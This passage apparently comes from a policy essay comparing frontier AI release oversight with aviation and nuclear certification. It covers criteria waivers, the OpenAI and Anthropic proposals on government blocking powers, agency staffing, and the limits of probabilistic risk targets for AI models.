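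Separate procedures for waiving, adding and substituting criteria are harder to transfer, because someone other than the applicant must be able to refuse. Adding a criterion is the simplest of the three. If a model proved able during training to navigate the internet by itself, *Certified Safe* would add a special condition requiring it to obey the files that tell automated visitors which parts of a website they may use. Substituting a criterion requires showing that two safeguards are equally safe, which evaluators can rarely do. Waivers are the most dangerous if companies can grant their own. OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases works like a waiver that a competitor can trigger.

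OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals would give the government very different powers to block a release. Khan points out that under OpenAI's, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic's would let an agency prohibit further releases if the developer's assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, which the enforcement provisions do not quantify. One of its suggested safeguards against overreach would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would leave the agency much weaker than the FAA, which has to make its own finding that an aircraft has no unsafe feature.

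Any such agency would also need staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges a shortage of qualified auditing organisations but notes that product-testing laboratories grew once there was enough demand. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks that having the government assess them could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry to do so.

Probability limits tied to severity, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, are the least ready to transfer to frontier AI. Engineers calculate rates that low from the measured failure rates of separate parts, and an AI model has no comparable parts. A model is more like aircraft software, which the FAA judges by its development process. A government could still set an overall risk goal for frontier AI without testing each model against it, as the NRC did for reactors.
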